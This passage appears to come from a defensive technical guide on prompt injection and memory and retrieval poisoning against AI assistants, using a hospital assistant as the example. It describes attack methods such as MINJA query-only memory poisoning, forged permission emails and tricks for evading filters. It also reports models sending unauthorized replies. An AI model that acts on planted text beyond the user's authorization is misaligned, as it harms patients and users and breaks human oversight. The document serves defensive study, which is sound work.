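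Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success within 200 would be almost certain, so the attack must nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. Testers have to measure the risk from repeated attempts because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

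Even the best models may be vulnerable to attack during long office tasks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them.

The older rates are probably more outdated for some attacks and models than for others. An 80% chance of running malicious code from an email is likely far too high for the leading closed models, which now resist most instructions to steal data or damage systems, but it could still be realistic for some open models. There is less reason to discount the older rates for steps that fit the user's task, because Gray Swan's benchmark counts irreversible harm, such as data theft and unauthorized payments, and would not count a slanted recommendation or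 an unnecessary search. In the hidden-goal tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still used the hidden goal more than half the time when it was close to the user's request.

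## Why the text alone does not reveal the attacker's intent

Current models refuse most planted text that openly tells them to steal data, but they do worse with text that fits the user's task. Software that reads each text and rejects malicious ones cannot work against some attacks, because an honest person could have written exactly the same text.

### The same note from two people

An honest update and an attack can contain exactly the same text. Suppose a records clerk merges two files and tells a hospital's AI assistant that patient A's record has moved to number B. The statement is true, and the assistant should use B from then on. If an attacker types the same sentence when the record hasn't moved, and the assistant acts on it, a doctor will see the wrong patient's results.

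A rule that uses only the text has to treat the two notes alike. If it accepts them, the attack works, and if it rejects them, the clerk's correction is lost. Choosing at random doesn't help either. A rule that accepts the note with probability p makes an error with probability p when the attacker wrote it and 1 − p when the clerk did, and

p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) prove a more general version in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. In their version, the rule can use everything the agent observes, including its memory, tool results and the outcome of any checks. The same limit applies whenever all of that is identical in the two cases.

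A more powerful detector wouldn't escape this limit, because no amount of computing can distinguish two identical inputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under a cryptographic assumption, that filters much faster than the model can't catch every adversarial prompt. That is a different limit, which a slower filter might get around.

The argument has three premises, and each can fail in practice.

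One reason is that a careful attacker can write what an honest person would, although many attackers give themselves away with override phrases or strings of nonsense. In the last round of MINJA, the query-only attack on shared memory, the attacker submits an ordinary question with nothing added. Dong and colleagues took these questions word for word from the datasets, so a check on the final question alone can't detect the attack.

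Another premise is that the rule's only input is the text. Most applications could also use the sender's account, the time and the hospital's databases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian stress that their theorem doesn't prove that indistinguishable cases exist in every system. They also stress that a trusted verifier can remove the ambiguity.

The argument also leaves out a third option besides accepting or rejecting, which is to hold every such note until somebody confirms it. This adds some delay but treats both notes alike and gets both right, though only because the person confirming knows something that the text doesn't contain.

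### False statements that contain no instruction

Instructions and data reach the model in a single stream of text. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the user's text as a command. There is no such guarantee for a language model, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely.

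An attacker's note that falsely says a patient's record has moved would still work on a model that never follows instructions in retrieved text, because the note only states a supposed fact. An assistant that believes it will open the wrong record the next time a doctor asks about the patient. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since a database that uses them will store a false dose as readily as a correct one.

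OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that detecting an attack that resembles social engineering is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish strong-signal attacks, which use telltale wording such as a command to remember something, from weak-signal attacks, which read like legitimate content. They find that defenses against prompt injection do not fully protect against attackers who plant false memories.

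*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested a memory system that Karunanidhi had helped to build, using LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. For each question, the attacker added three short exchanges that plainly stated a wrong answer, for example that a user had 15 playlists instead of 20. These exchanges made up 1.2% of the stored text and reduced the system's accuracy from 85% to 30%. The system screened everything before storing it. This screening had caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in other tests, but it rejected none of the 360 false memories.

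Karunanidhi tested only one screening system, but the explanation applies to others. A screening system could detect the false number of playlists only if it had the true one, and then the assistant wouldn't need the memory.

Ignoring everything that outsiders write would stop such attacks, but it would also discard true statements that the user needs. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The assistant has to find out whether that is true.

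Training a model to resist injected instructions doesn't teach it to make this judgment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection. Users asked only for a summary of their email, but some emails contained a claim that the assistant already had permission to reply. Llama sent a reply in 54.0% of these cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. The rates were almost as high for emails without the claim, so both models mainly failed to track what the user had authorized.

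### Detection tests on MINJA

Dong and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could recognize MINJA's malicious queries. They asked it either whether the query suggested that one patient's data was stored under another's name (a tailored prompt) or whether the query might contain any risk (a general prompt).

| Agent and dataset | Malicious queries flagged, tailored prompt | Malicious queries flagged, general prompt | Harmless queries flagged, general prompt |
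|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| RAP, shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering, MMLU | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The tailored prompt did very well on the hospital agent and detected nothing on the other two. This is unsurprising, because the attacker's note on the shopping agent was about a product being out of stock, which has nothing to do with patients' data. An operator can write a tailored check only for an attack someone has already thought of. The general prompt worked on more agents, but on MIMIC-III it flagged 68% of the harmless queries. Dong and colleagues don't explain why it did so much better on eICU.

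They also don't report false alarms for the tailored prompt. The important false alarms would come from honest notes about moved records, but their harmless test queries were ordinary questions. The clerk's note matches the prompt's description exactly, so the tailored check would presumably flag it every time. The high detection rates also suggest that the tested queries still included the attacker's note, since the last round's shortened question contains nothing for a detector to flag.

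Filtering stored records by their embeddings is also difficult. The retriever returns a malicious record only if its question is close to the victim's, so the record has to be on the same topic as the benign records around it. Many agents compare only the questions, so the embedding may not cover the stored reasoning at all. When Dong and colleagues plotted the embeddings, the malicious and benign records were thoroughly mixed.

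Their plot probably overstates the problem, because it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, and records that overlap in the picture may be separable in the full space. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes an anomaly detector that ranked a random MINJA record as more suspicious than a random harmless one 91.4% of the time (its AUROC, on which guessing scores 50%). At its alarm threshold, though, it caught 40% of MINJA records in one test and 80% to 100% in others. *MIND* (2026) reports a trained boundary that clearly separated poisoned memories from benign ones. Detectors like these can learn how records from a known attack tend to differ from normal ones, but they can't separate the clerk's note from the attacker's, because identical texts have identical embeddings.

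Existing detectors also handle small differences in wording poorly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, that clause claimed that the assistant had permission to act. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, had AUROCs of 43% and 59% at telling the emails apart, close to guessing. A detector trained on such pairs might do better, since the emails weren't identical, but it would still be unable to determine which claims of permission were true.

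Ordinary text around an instruction can also hide it from a detector. In tests described in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), one instruction scored 0.523 for maliciousness by itself and 0.070 inside a document. Length didn't cause the drop, since the instruction scored 0.007 on the ProtectAI-v2 detector when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text, but 0.600 in neutral padding of the same length. A tester who tries payloads only in isolation may therefore greatly overestimate how well a detector works.

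### How few alarms would be real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 notes to the hospital assistant is malicious, and a detector catches 90% of those but flags 5% of harmless notes. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 notes.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Alarms | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |

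Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, are real attacks. If staff spent two minutes on each alarm, they would need about 170 hours to find the 90 attacks, and they would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. With the general prompt's results on MIMIC-III, about one alarm in 750 would be real.

For at least half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about 0.09% of honest notes. The published tests are far too small to establish a rate that low. Even the shopping agent's result of no false alarms in 50 harmless queries is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%.

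The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on it. If 1 in 10 notes were malicious, two-thirds of the alarms would be real. A narrow search can also raise that share. When Khodayari and colleagues searched the web for phrases typical of prompt injection, they confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 matches, or 49%. Many of the others came from tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. The share is high because those phrases are rare on ordinary pages, but such a search misses attackers who avoid them.

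### Plausibility, corroboration and the user's request

A capable model can evaluate a note in context by checking whether the claim is plausible, whether other sources agree, and whether acting on it would serve the user's request. These checks help, especially against careless attackers.

A careful attacker will choose ordinary claims, such as that a record has moved, over ones that a plausibility check might catch, such as a maximum dose 100 times the usual one. Sunil and colleagues tested a defense that gave each new memory a trust score from 0 to 1, based partly on a model's own assessment. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defense stored 82 entries, 54 of them malicious. All 82 had a score of 1, so no stricter threshold could have separated the malicious entries from the other 28. With GPT-4o-mini, the defense rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. Newer models may judge better,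 but they would still be judging how convincing an entry is.

Corroboration is useful if the other sources are independent of the attacker. *MAFIA* (2026) evaluates A-MemGuard, a defense that works out what each retrieved record implies and flags those that look unsafe or disagree with the rest. Across nine pairs of patients, it flagged malicious records 72% to 81% of the times they appeared in the results, but it also flagged benign ones 41% to 48% of the time. The attacker had planted 90 records for each pair, enough to corroborate one another.

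Such a check can also flag a true correction as an attack. When the clerk moves patient A's record, every older entry still gives the old number, so the correct note is the one that disagrees with the rest.

The user's request is often the best of the three signals. A doctor who asks for a summary of the inbox hasn't asked the assistant to send anything. In tests by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, ordinary emails claiming that permission already existed made Claude Sonnet 4.6 send an unauthorized reply in only 0.67% of cases. After a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly rewrote the emails using feedback on each failure, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

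These rates are probably higher than they would be for a cautious product, because the system prompt told the assistant to send emails without asking the user first. Still, they show that the model can't judge whether an instruction fits the user's request unless it knows what the user really said, and it couldn't tell a genuine quotation from a forged one.

Clearer information from the user helped a lot. In another experiment, an email thread contained a request the user had authorized and an unauthorized request to contact an outsider. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34% of cases. When the user stated in advance that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 65% to 12%.

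### Checking which instructions the model means to follow

Even if software can't tell what the attacker intends, it may be able to tell which instructions the model is about to follow. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in IntentGuard, which is designed for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. IntentGuard looks only for those instructions, because an instruction in an email does no harm if the model ignores it.

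The developer first labels each part of the prompt as trusted or untrusted. IntentGuard then makes the model list the instructions it will follow at the start of its reasoning, and revise the list at the end in case the attacker's text has changed which instructions the model will follow. Software compares each listed instruction with the prompt to find where it came from. If an instruction came from an untrusted part, the software either asks the user for confirmation or masks the suspicious passage and runs the model again.

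Kang and colleagues tested the masking version on two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Mind2Web. The table gives results for their strongest adaptive attack, in which another language model kept rewriting the injection to get past the defense.

| Model and tasks | Attack success without defense | Attack success with IntentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, AgentDojo | 72.3% | 9.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B, AgentDojo | 73.1% | 10.4% |
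| Qwen3-32B, Mind2Web | 100% | 8.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B, Mind2Web | 72.6% | 10.9% |

On tasks without attacks, the defense raised no false alarms, and performance fell in only one of the four combinations, from 84% to 81%. These are strong results against an attacker who knows the defense, but about one in ten attacks still succeeds, and the attacker may be able to try many times.

The weak point is the model's list, which can be incomplete. On AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B carried out 30.2% of all instructions. More than a third of these (10.9% of all instructions) were missing from its list.

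IntentGuard is also consistent with the identical-text argument, because it treats every instruction from an untrusted source as malicious, whether a clerk or an attacker wrote it. Kang and colleagues accept that some tasks, such as completing a to-do list in an email, require the model to follow outside instructions, and they leave those for the user to approve. The defense depends on labels that record where the text came from. In MINJA, the attacker's note arrives as a user's query, which the simplest labeling would mark as trusted. A false dose in a guideline isn't an instruction, so it would never appear on IntentGuard's list of instructions.

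### Provenance, authority and an independent check

Three kinds of information could separate the clerk's note from the attacker's. None of them is in the note itself.

| Information | Clerk's note | Attacker's note | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance: who wrote it, and by what route it arrived | A records office account | A patient's portal account | The attacker has stolen a clerk's account |
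| Authority: whether that person may make the change | Clerks may move records | Patients may not | The operator has given too many people permission |
| Independent check: whether another source confirms it | The patient index lists the new number | The patient index shows no move | The index is out of date, or the attacker can edit it |

Provenance alone doesn't settle whether a statement is true, because, as Karunanidhi points out, text from an untrusted source may be accurate and text from a trusted one may be wrong. A patient's report of an allergy is worth storing even though it comes through the portal, and a clerk can mistype a record number. If the assistant checks what each source is authorized to request, it can refuse a patient's request to redirect a record without deciding whether the patient is lying.

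Checking a claim against an independent source comes closest to testing the claim itself. Sunil and colleagues suggest comparing any redirection with a database that users can't change. For a moved record, software can do this automatically, so frequent false alarms would matter much less than if staff had to investigate each one. The check must not rely on the assistant's memory, where the attacker may have planted supporting records. Some claims, such as a patient's account of last night's pain, have no independent source. In those cases, the assistant can tell the doctor that the information came from the patient.

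To check whether an application uses any of this information, a tester can use a clerk's account and a patient's account to submit the same harmless note about a fictitious record, on separate copies of the system. The tester does this both with and without the move entered in the patient index. If the assistant accepts the note in all four cases, it is relying on the text alone.

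## Controlling what is stored and what is retrieved

Software can most easily record who wrote a text when the text arrives. If it doesn't, every later control has to rely on the wording to infer the source. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of the tradeoffs of defenses for agent memory, sorts these defenses by whether they act when the agent writes a record, when it retrieves one, or just before the record affects a decision.

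### Keeping users' memories apart

If each user has a separate memory, a patient's question can't become a worked example in a doctor's session. This closes the route that MINJA, the query-only attack by Dong and colleagues, depends on. A hospital that wants colleagues to benefit from each other's questions can instead separate memories by tenant, a group such as a ward whose members share records only with each other. The software should apply the separation before it ranks records, because a model told to disregard other people's records may still use them.

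The main cost is lost experience, because each new user's agent starts with few examples.

Dong and colleagues object that attackers can get around separate memories by using other identities, for example by hijacking an account. That is true, but they didn't test it, and they argue only that hijacking an account is easier than getting a system designer's privileges. The hospital should compare it with using an ordinary patient login. With separate memories, the attacker has to take over the account of the particular doctor they want to mislead, and the damage stays within that doctor's sessions. Dong and colleagues still recommend memory isolation, along with strong user authentication. Their objection matters most after a break-in, because a planted record stays in memory after the doctor changes the password, so staff who deal with a stolen account should review everything stored through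 it.

Rate limits have a similar weakness, since an attacker can split the queries among several accounts. With a limit of ten queries a day per account, eight accounts could finish a 75-query attack in one day, while a single account would need eight days. Separation also does not stop a referral letter or a prefilled link from planting a false record in the doctor's own memory.

### Deciding what the agent may store

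In the MINJA tests, the hospital agent stored every record because its users couldn't judge the results. The shopping agent, whose users could judge the results, stored only queries it had carried out correctly, but the attack worked there too. Confirmation that a result is correct should therefore come from someone other than the user who made the query, or from a database that user can't edit.

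A safer default is to keep each new record in the user's own memory and share it only after a staff member approves it. The reviewer has to see the stored reasoning as well as the question, because the question in a finished MINJA record looks ordinary. Reviewing 200 records a day at one minute each would take more than three hours, and tired reviewers would start approving everything. The hospital should therefore consider only a few kinds of record for sharing, such as instructions for querying the laboratory database.

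According to Dash and colleagues, the simplest first line of defense is a set of precise, narrow rules about what an agent may store. For the patient portal, such a rule might let the agent store a patient's preferred language but no statements about doses or the location of records. The rule would block the attacker's false note without anyone having to judge whether it is true. Because it would also block true statements, a patient who reports an allergy would need another route, such as a form that a nurse checks before updating the chart.

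### Keeping provenance labels attached

A provenance label should include an identifier for the original document, along with the author, route and date. The software has to copy the label to every chunk, because the retriever may return page four of a letter without page one. The software must also store the label in a separate field that authors can't edit. Otherwise an outsider could type the guidelines committee's name into a letter and pass it off as the committee's work.

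Labels are easily lost when an agent rewrites text. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that reads an untrusted web page and saves a note about it in its own words, so the note looks like the agent's own harmless memory. Karunanidhi describes two other ways to hide an untrusted origin: a trusted tool can repeat the attacker's text, and several planted sources can appear to confirm one another.

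The remedy is for anything derived from an untrusted source to inherit that source's label. If the assistant summarizes a guideline and an outside letter together, the summary gets the letter's lower level of trust. The assistant can still show the summary to a doctor but can't act on it until independent evidence supports it. Karunanidhi reports that no attacks succeeded in a test of this design and that no legitimate function was lost. In a busy hospital, though, much of the work begins with outside letters, so much of the memory could get the lower label and staff would have many confirmations to make.

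Some systems combine a label with an assessment of the text itself. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that confident wording could earn a planted record a high score, and proposes using the lower of the two scores:

trust = min(provenance score, content score)

Suppose a note from the portal has a provenance score of 0.3 and is so well written that its content score is 1.0. Its trust is 0.3, and better writing can't raise it. The rule doesn't help when the attacker and the honest author have the same provenance score, as two doctors on the same ward would.

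Signatures have a similar limit. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a cryptographic signature proves only that an authorized component wrote a record. A hijacked plug-in with write permission could sign false records that pass every check. Labels are still necessary, because *SMSR* proves that, under its assumptions, no fixed filter that sees only the query and the record's content is guaranteed to stop every attacker.

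### Trust scores and time decay

Sunil and colleagues tested trust scores on a hospital agent, basing each score mostly on the record itself. A model first assessed whether the agent's code was safe, relevant to the question and correct. The system also checked for dangerous code and typical attack wording, such as an instruction to use one patient's record in place of another's. It stored only records with high scores. At retrieval, it lowered each record's score as the record aged, dropped records below a threshold and ranked the rest by both similarity and trust.

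They sent 101 attack queries to the system, using a different model in each of two runs.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Records considered | 23 | 151 |
| Records stored | 0 | 82 |
| Malicious records stored | 0 | 54 |
| Scores of rejected records | 0 to 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Scores of stored records | None stored | All 1.0 |

Even a threshold just above 0.4 would have given the same results. The first run blocked the attack by leaving the agent with no memory. Karunanidhi warns that an attack success rate doesn't show this over-blocking, so a tester should also report the share of honest records that the system stores.

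The system compared the agent's answers with the correct ones from the dataset, and its checks included wording typical of the attack. A working hospital would have neither advantage. Sunil and colleagues don't explain how the 54 malicious records got through, although the records contained a label that the keyword check was supposed to catch.

Neither run was much of a test of time decay. The first stored nothing that could decay, and in the second, a simulation with a threshold of 0.5 kept all 82 records. Dong and colleagues argue that decay won't stop MINJA because the attacker can act just before the victim does. Decay could even help the attacker by removing older correct records, which otherwise weaken the attack. If trust falls by 1% a day, a correct record that starts at 1.0 drops below 0.5 after 69 days, while a false one planted yesterday still has 0.99. Decay suits information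 that goes out of date, such as a ward's bed numbers, better than it suits a patient's history.

### Paraphrasing, perplexity and masking

Chang and colleagues tested three inexpensive defenses against the optimized tokens from their black-box search.

One defense paraphrases the user's question before searching, in the hope that text tuned to the original wording will no longer match. Chang and colleagues tested it with five paraphrases per question. On eight of the 11 collections, the planted text still reached the top five for more than 90% of questions. The defense did best on a collection of COVID-19 research, where the rate fell to about 44%. They then tuned the tokens in the planted text to the average embedding of several paraphrases and tested the result on other paraphrases. This restored the attack on every collection. On MS MARCO, the rate was 69.8% without the defense, 67.9%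 with it and 79.1% after the attacker adapted. Paraphrasing also adds a model call to each search and might change a detail that matters, such as a drug's name.

Another defense rejects text with high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds the text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model assigns to token tᵢ given the tokens before it. Optimized tokens usually read as nonsense, so they raise the perplexity. On the finance collection, FiQA, the planted texts had an average perplexity of 154.1, compared with 46.6 for clean documents. But when Chang and colleagues wrote each planted text twice in the same document, the average fell to 14.4, because the second copy is almost perfectly predictable from the first. If it were completely predictable, the perplexity of the whole would be the square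 root of 154.1, or about 12.

A check for repeated passages would catch this trick, but not a forged guideline in ordinary prose, whose perplexity is already normal.

The third defense, token masking, replaces some of a document's tokens with a blank marker before embedding it. Masking ten random tokens had no effect on the attack. If a planted text has 100 tokens and ten of them are optimized, masking ten at random removes only one optimized token on average, and attacks with just five optimized tokens had reached a recall of 73.4% on FiQA. Masking exactly the right tokens did reduce retrieval, but a defender would have to know which ones to mask, and many were common words such as "business".

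### Filtering retrieved passages

Filters applied after retrieval check the passages themselves for signs of poisoning. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues describe one such filter, FilterRAG, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It relies on the fact that texts made by the PoisonedRAG method pack the question and the false answer into a short space. For each passage, a small language model answers the question using only that passage. The filter then counts how often words similar to those in the question and that answer occur in the passage, and divides by the number of different words in the passage. A planted text with 12 such occurrences and 40 different words scores 0.30, so the filter removes it at the usual threshold of 0.2. A longer guideline chunk with 15 occurrences and 150 different words scores 0.10, so the filter keeps it.

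The table shows how the threshold affected results with GPT-4 on MS MARCO. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 82.4% of the time.

| Threshold | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 28.0% |

With a threshold of 0.2, the system did almost as well as one with no planted text, which answered 85.1% of questions correctly. A second version, which trains a classifier on several measures, did slightly better. With GPT-4 and the 0.2 threshold, white-box attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time, but the share of correct answers on MS MARCO fell to 72.9%.

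These tests were easy in one respect, because Edemacu and colleagues always gave the filter two planted and two clean passages and passed two to the model. Removing the planted pair therefore left exactly the right number. They tested only the PoisonedRAG attack. An attacker could lower a planted text's score by adding varied, harmless sentences. The filter might also discard a legitimate entry from a dosing table, because it is short and consists almost entirely of the answer.

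TRIS does compare passages with one another. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, describe three layers:

1. A second embedding model embeds the retrieved passages again, and software sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
2. A word-matching check removes any passage whose first 20 tokens nearly repeat the question.
3. A language model answers the question from its training and then judges each passage separately, removing those that strongly contradict its answer without evidence of a genuine update.

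They tested it on PoisonedRAG, with 100 questions from each of three collections, five planted texts per question, and 50 retrieved passages. The first two layers cut the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA, and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. The next table shows what the layers contributed on Natural Questions.

| Layers in use | Success of copied-question attack | Success of white-box attack | Added time per query |
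|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | About 74% | None |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% | 13 ms |
| Word matching | 4% | About 71% | 8 ms |
| Clustering and word matching | 3% | 53% | 12 ms |
| Clustering and model's judgment | 11% | 27.8% | 2.3 s |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% | 15.2 s |

The word-matching check accounts for most of the headline result, but an attacker can avoid it by rewording the question at the start of the planted text. Rewording barely affected retrieval, and the attack success rate with the first two layers rose to 32%. Adding the model's judgment cut that rate to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per query.

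Clustering also removes a lot of good evidence. In the rewording test on Natural Questions, it discarded about 17 of the 50 passages, of which only two or three were planted. TRIS also needs many passages. With only five retrieved, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues blame unreliable clustering, but a safety rule may contribute. If the layers reject every passage, TRIS passes them all to the model, so the attack would get through when all five are planted.

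The model's judgment depends on what it learned in training. On ten questions about events after its training, it declined to judge any passage. That is the right behavior, but it means only the other two layers can check passages about a patient's own dose. The exception for genuine updates is also risky, since CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG both present the false answer as the latest finding. Bin Munir and colleagues didn't test TRIS against those attacks, or against an attacker who knows which second embedding model it uses. They also acknowledge that two earlier defenses, TrustRAG and RobustRAG, performed about as well as TRIS once properly tuned. A filter like this is worth adding to stop careless attackers, but it doesn't justify relaxing the hospital's rules on who can write to the store.

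### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When a doctor reports a wrong dose, the hospital needs to know which passages the model was given. The application should save the text and provenance label of every retrieved passage with each answer, because searching again later may return different passages.

Xu and colleagues list two methods for tracing a bad answer back to the passages behind it. RAGForensics uses a language model to examine the passages in light of the suspect answer, and *Who Taught the Lie?* scores each passage's responsibility using signals from the retrieval and the response.

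Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe TRACE, which can run before the model answers and doesn't need to know which answer is wrong. It measures the influence of each token in a passage as

influence(xᵢ) = ‖ ∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x₁ … xₙ) ‖

Here xᵢ is the token's embedding and y is a stock opening such as "Yes, the answer is:". The gradient shows how much a tiny change to xᵢ would affect the chance that the model begins with y. TRACE selects the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It then looks for words or phrases that recur across passages. Suppose "20 mg" stands out in four of five passages. TRACE repeats the calculation with "20 mg" as the predicted text and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens recur in at least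 three passages. The passages containing the phrase are the ones to investigate.

With these settings, TRACE detected 88.1% of PoisonedRAG attacks across three small open models and raised false alarms on 13.2% of clean questions. Because attacks are rare, most alarms would be false. The method is therefore more useful after a complaint, when there is reason to suspect the answer.

TRACE detects agreement between passages, which also occurs when the passages are genuine. When at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39.2%, although this test had only 17 questions. Automatically deleting flagged passages could therefore remove several correct guidelines at once. TRACE can also miss a single planted document, because no other passage repeats its content. The calculation requires white-box access to a model.

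A hospital with a closed model can rerun the question with one saved passage at a time. Any passage that produces the wrong answer by itself is suspect. Removing passages one at a time is less reliable because, if two texts were planted, the one that remains can still produce the wrong answer.

### Removing every copy

Staff should first quarantine a suspect passage by blocking its retrieval but keeping a copy as evidence. If it proves to be planted, deleting that chunk isn't enough.

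| What may remain | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Other chunks of the document, and their vectors | The document identifier in the label |
| Other texts from the same sender | The account and route in the label |
| Summaries and memory records based on the text | The sources listed with each record, and searches for the claim in several wordings |
| Records of actions the agent took because of it | The logs of tool calls, matched by time and session |
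| Copies in letters, files and patients' charts | A review of what staff did with the affected answers |
| Backups and saved answers | The date on which the text arrived |

Memory is the easiest place to overlook, although one attack can leave dozens of records there. If memory records don't list their sources, the only thorough option may be to restore the memory to its state before the attack, losing the legitimate records made since. After the cleanup, a tester should ask the original question again in several wordings, then repeat the test after a few days of normal use.

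### An order of work for the hospital assistant

The early steps close whole routes into the store, so they should come before any filter.

1. Stop portal sessions from writing to the shared memory, and quarantine the records that patients' accounts have already put there.
2. Keep new staff records private until a second person has approved both the question and the reasoning.
3. Label everything that arrives from now on, starting with referral letters and the ward inbox, and check that the labels survive chunking and summarizing.
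4. Label older documents where the upload logs allow it, and mark the rest as being of unknown origin.
5. Save the retrieved passages with every answer, under the same access rules as the patient's record.
6. Check any claim that a patient's record has moved against the patient index before storing it.
7. Try a retrieval filter on real questions, including short ones about doses, and keep it only if the share of correct answers holds up.
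8. Rehearse a removal: add a harmless marked sentence to a test letter, let the assistant summarize it and store the result, and time how long staff take to find every copy.

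## Limiting what retrieved text can make the system do

Controls on the store will miss some planted text, so the hospital also has to limit the harm that text can do once the retriever returns it. It has to keep one false passage from overriding several true ones in the assistant's answers, and to decide, before the assistant reads anything an outsider could have written, which actions the assistant may take.

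### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so a planted one can discredit the rest, as in the CorruptRAG attack. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which avoids this by having the model answer the question once for each passage. Each prompt contains only one passage, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer generated from it. Software then combines the answers.

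When the possible answers are known in advance, the software can have the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then take a vote. Suppose a doctor asks for a drug's maximum daily dose, which is 20 mg, and the system retrieves five passages. Three give 20 mg, one doesn't mention the dose, and one is planted and gives 80 mg. The model replies that it doesn't know for the passage without a dose, so 20 mg wins by three votes to one.

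The attacker can add at most one vote per planted passage to a wrong answer. With k′ planted passages, the right answer is therefore certain to win if, among the clean passages,

votes for the right answer − votes for the runner-up > k′

Here 3 − 0 is greater than 1, so nothing the attacker writes in that one passage can change the result. Other combinations of five passages are less safe.

| Planted passages | What the clean passages give | What the planted passages give | Result |
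|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 mg three times, no answer once | 80 mg | 20 mg wins |
| 1 | 20 mg once, no answer three times | 80 mg | Tie |
| 1 | 20 mg twice, 30 mg once, no answer once | 30 mg | Tie |
| 2 | 20 mg twice, no answer once | 80 mg twice | Tie |
| 3 | 20 mg twice | 80 mg three times | 80 mg wins |

The case in the second row is likely for a rarely used drug, or for a patient's own dose, which may appear only in the discharge summary. In the third row, the attacker supports an outdated guideline that was already in the store.

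Free-text answers need a different method, because "20 mg" and "no more than 20 mg a day" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and keeps those whose count reaches a threshold. The threshold is the smaller of α × n and β, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords alone.

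For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3, and retrieved ten passages. Those settings don't suit a system that retrieves five. In the first row of the table, n is 4 and the threshold is 0.8, so "80 mg" passes with a single vote and both doses reach the final step. Raising α to 0.4 raises the threshold to 1.6, which excludes "80 mg".

With one planted passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. The system often withstood attacks on the other questions too, though without a guarantee. In tests, neither PoisonedRAG nor a prompt injection attack succeeded more than 15% of the time. Accuracy without an attack barely changed in most of the question-answering tests, but responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The models were small or old (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B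 and GPT-3.5), so the rates might be quite different with a current model, but the arithmetic of the vote would be the same.

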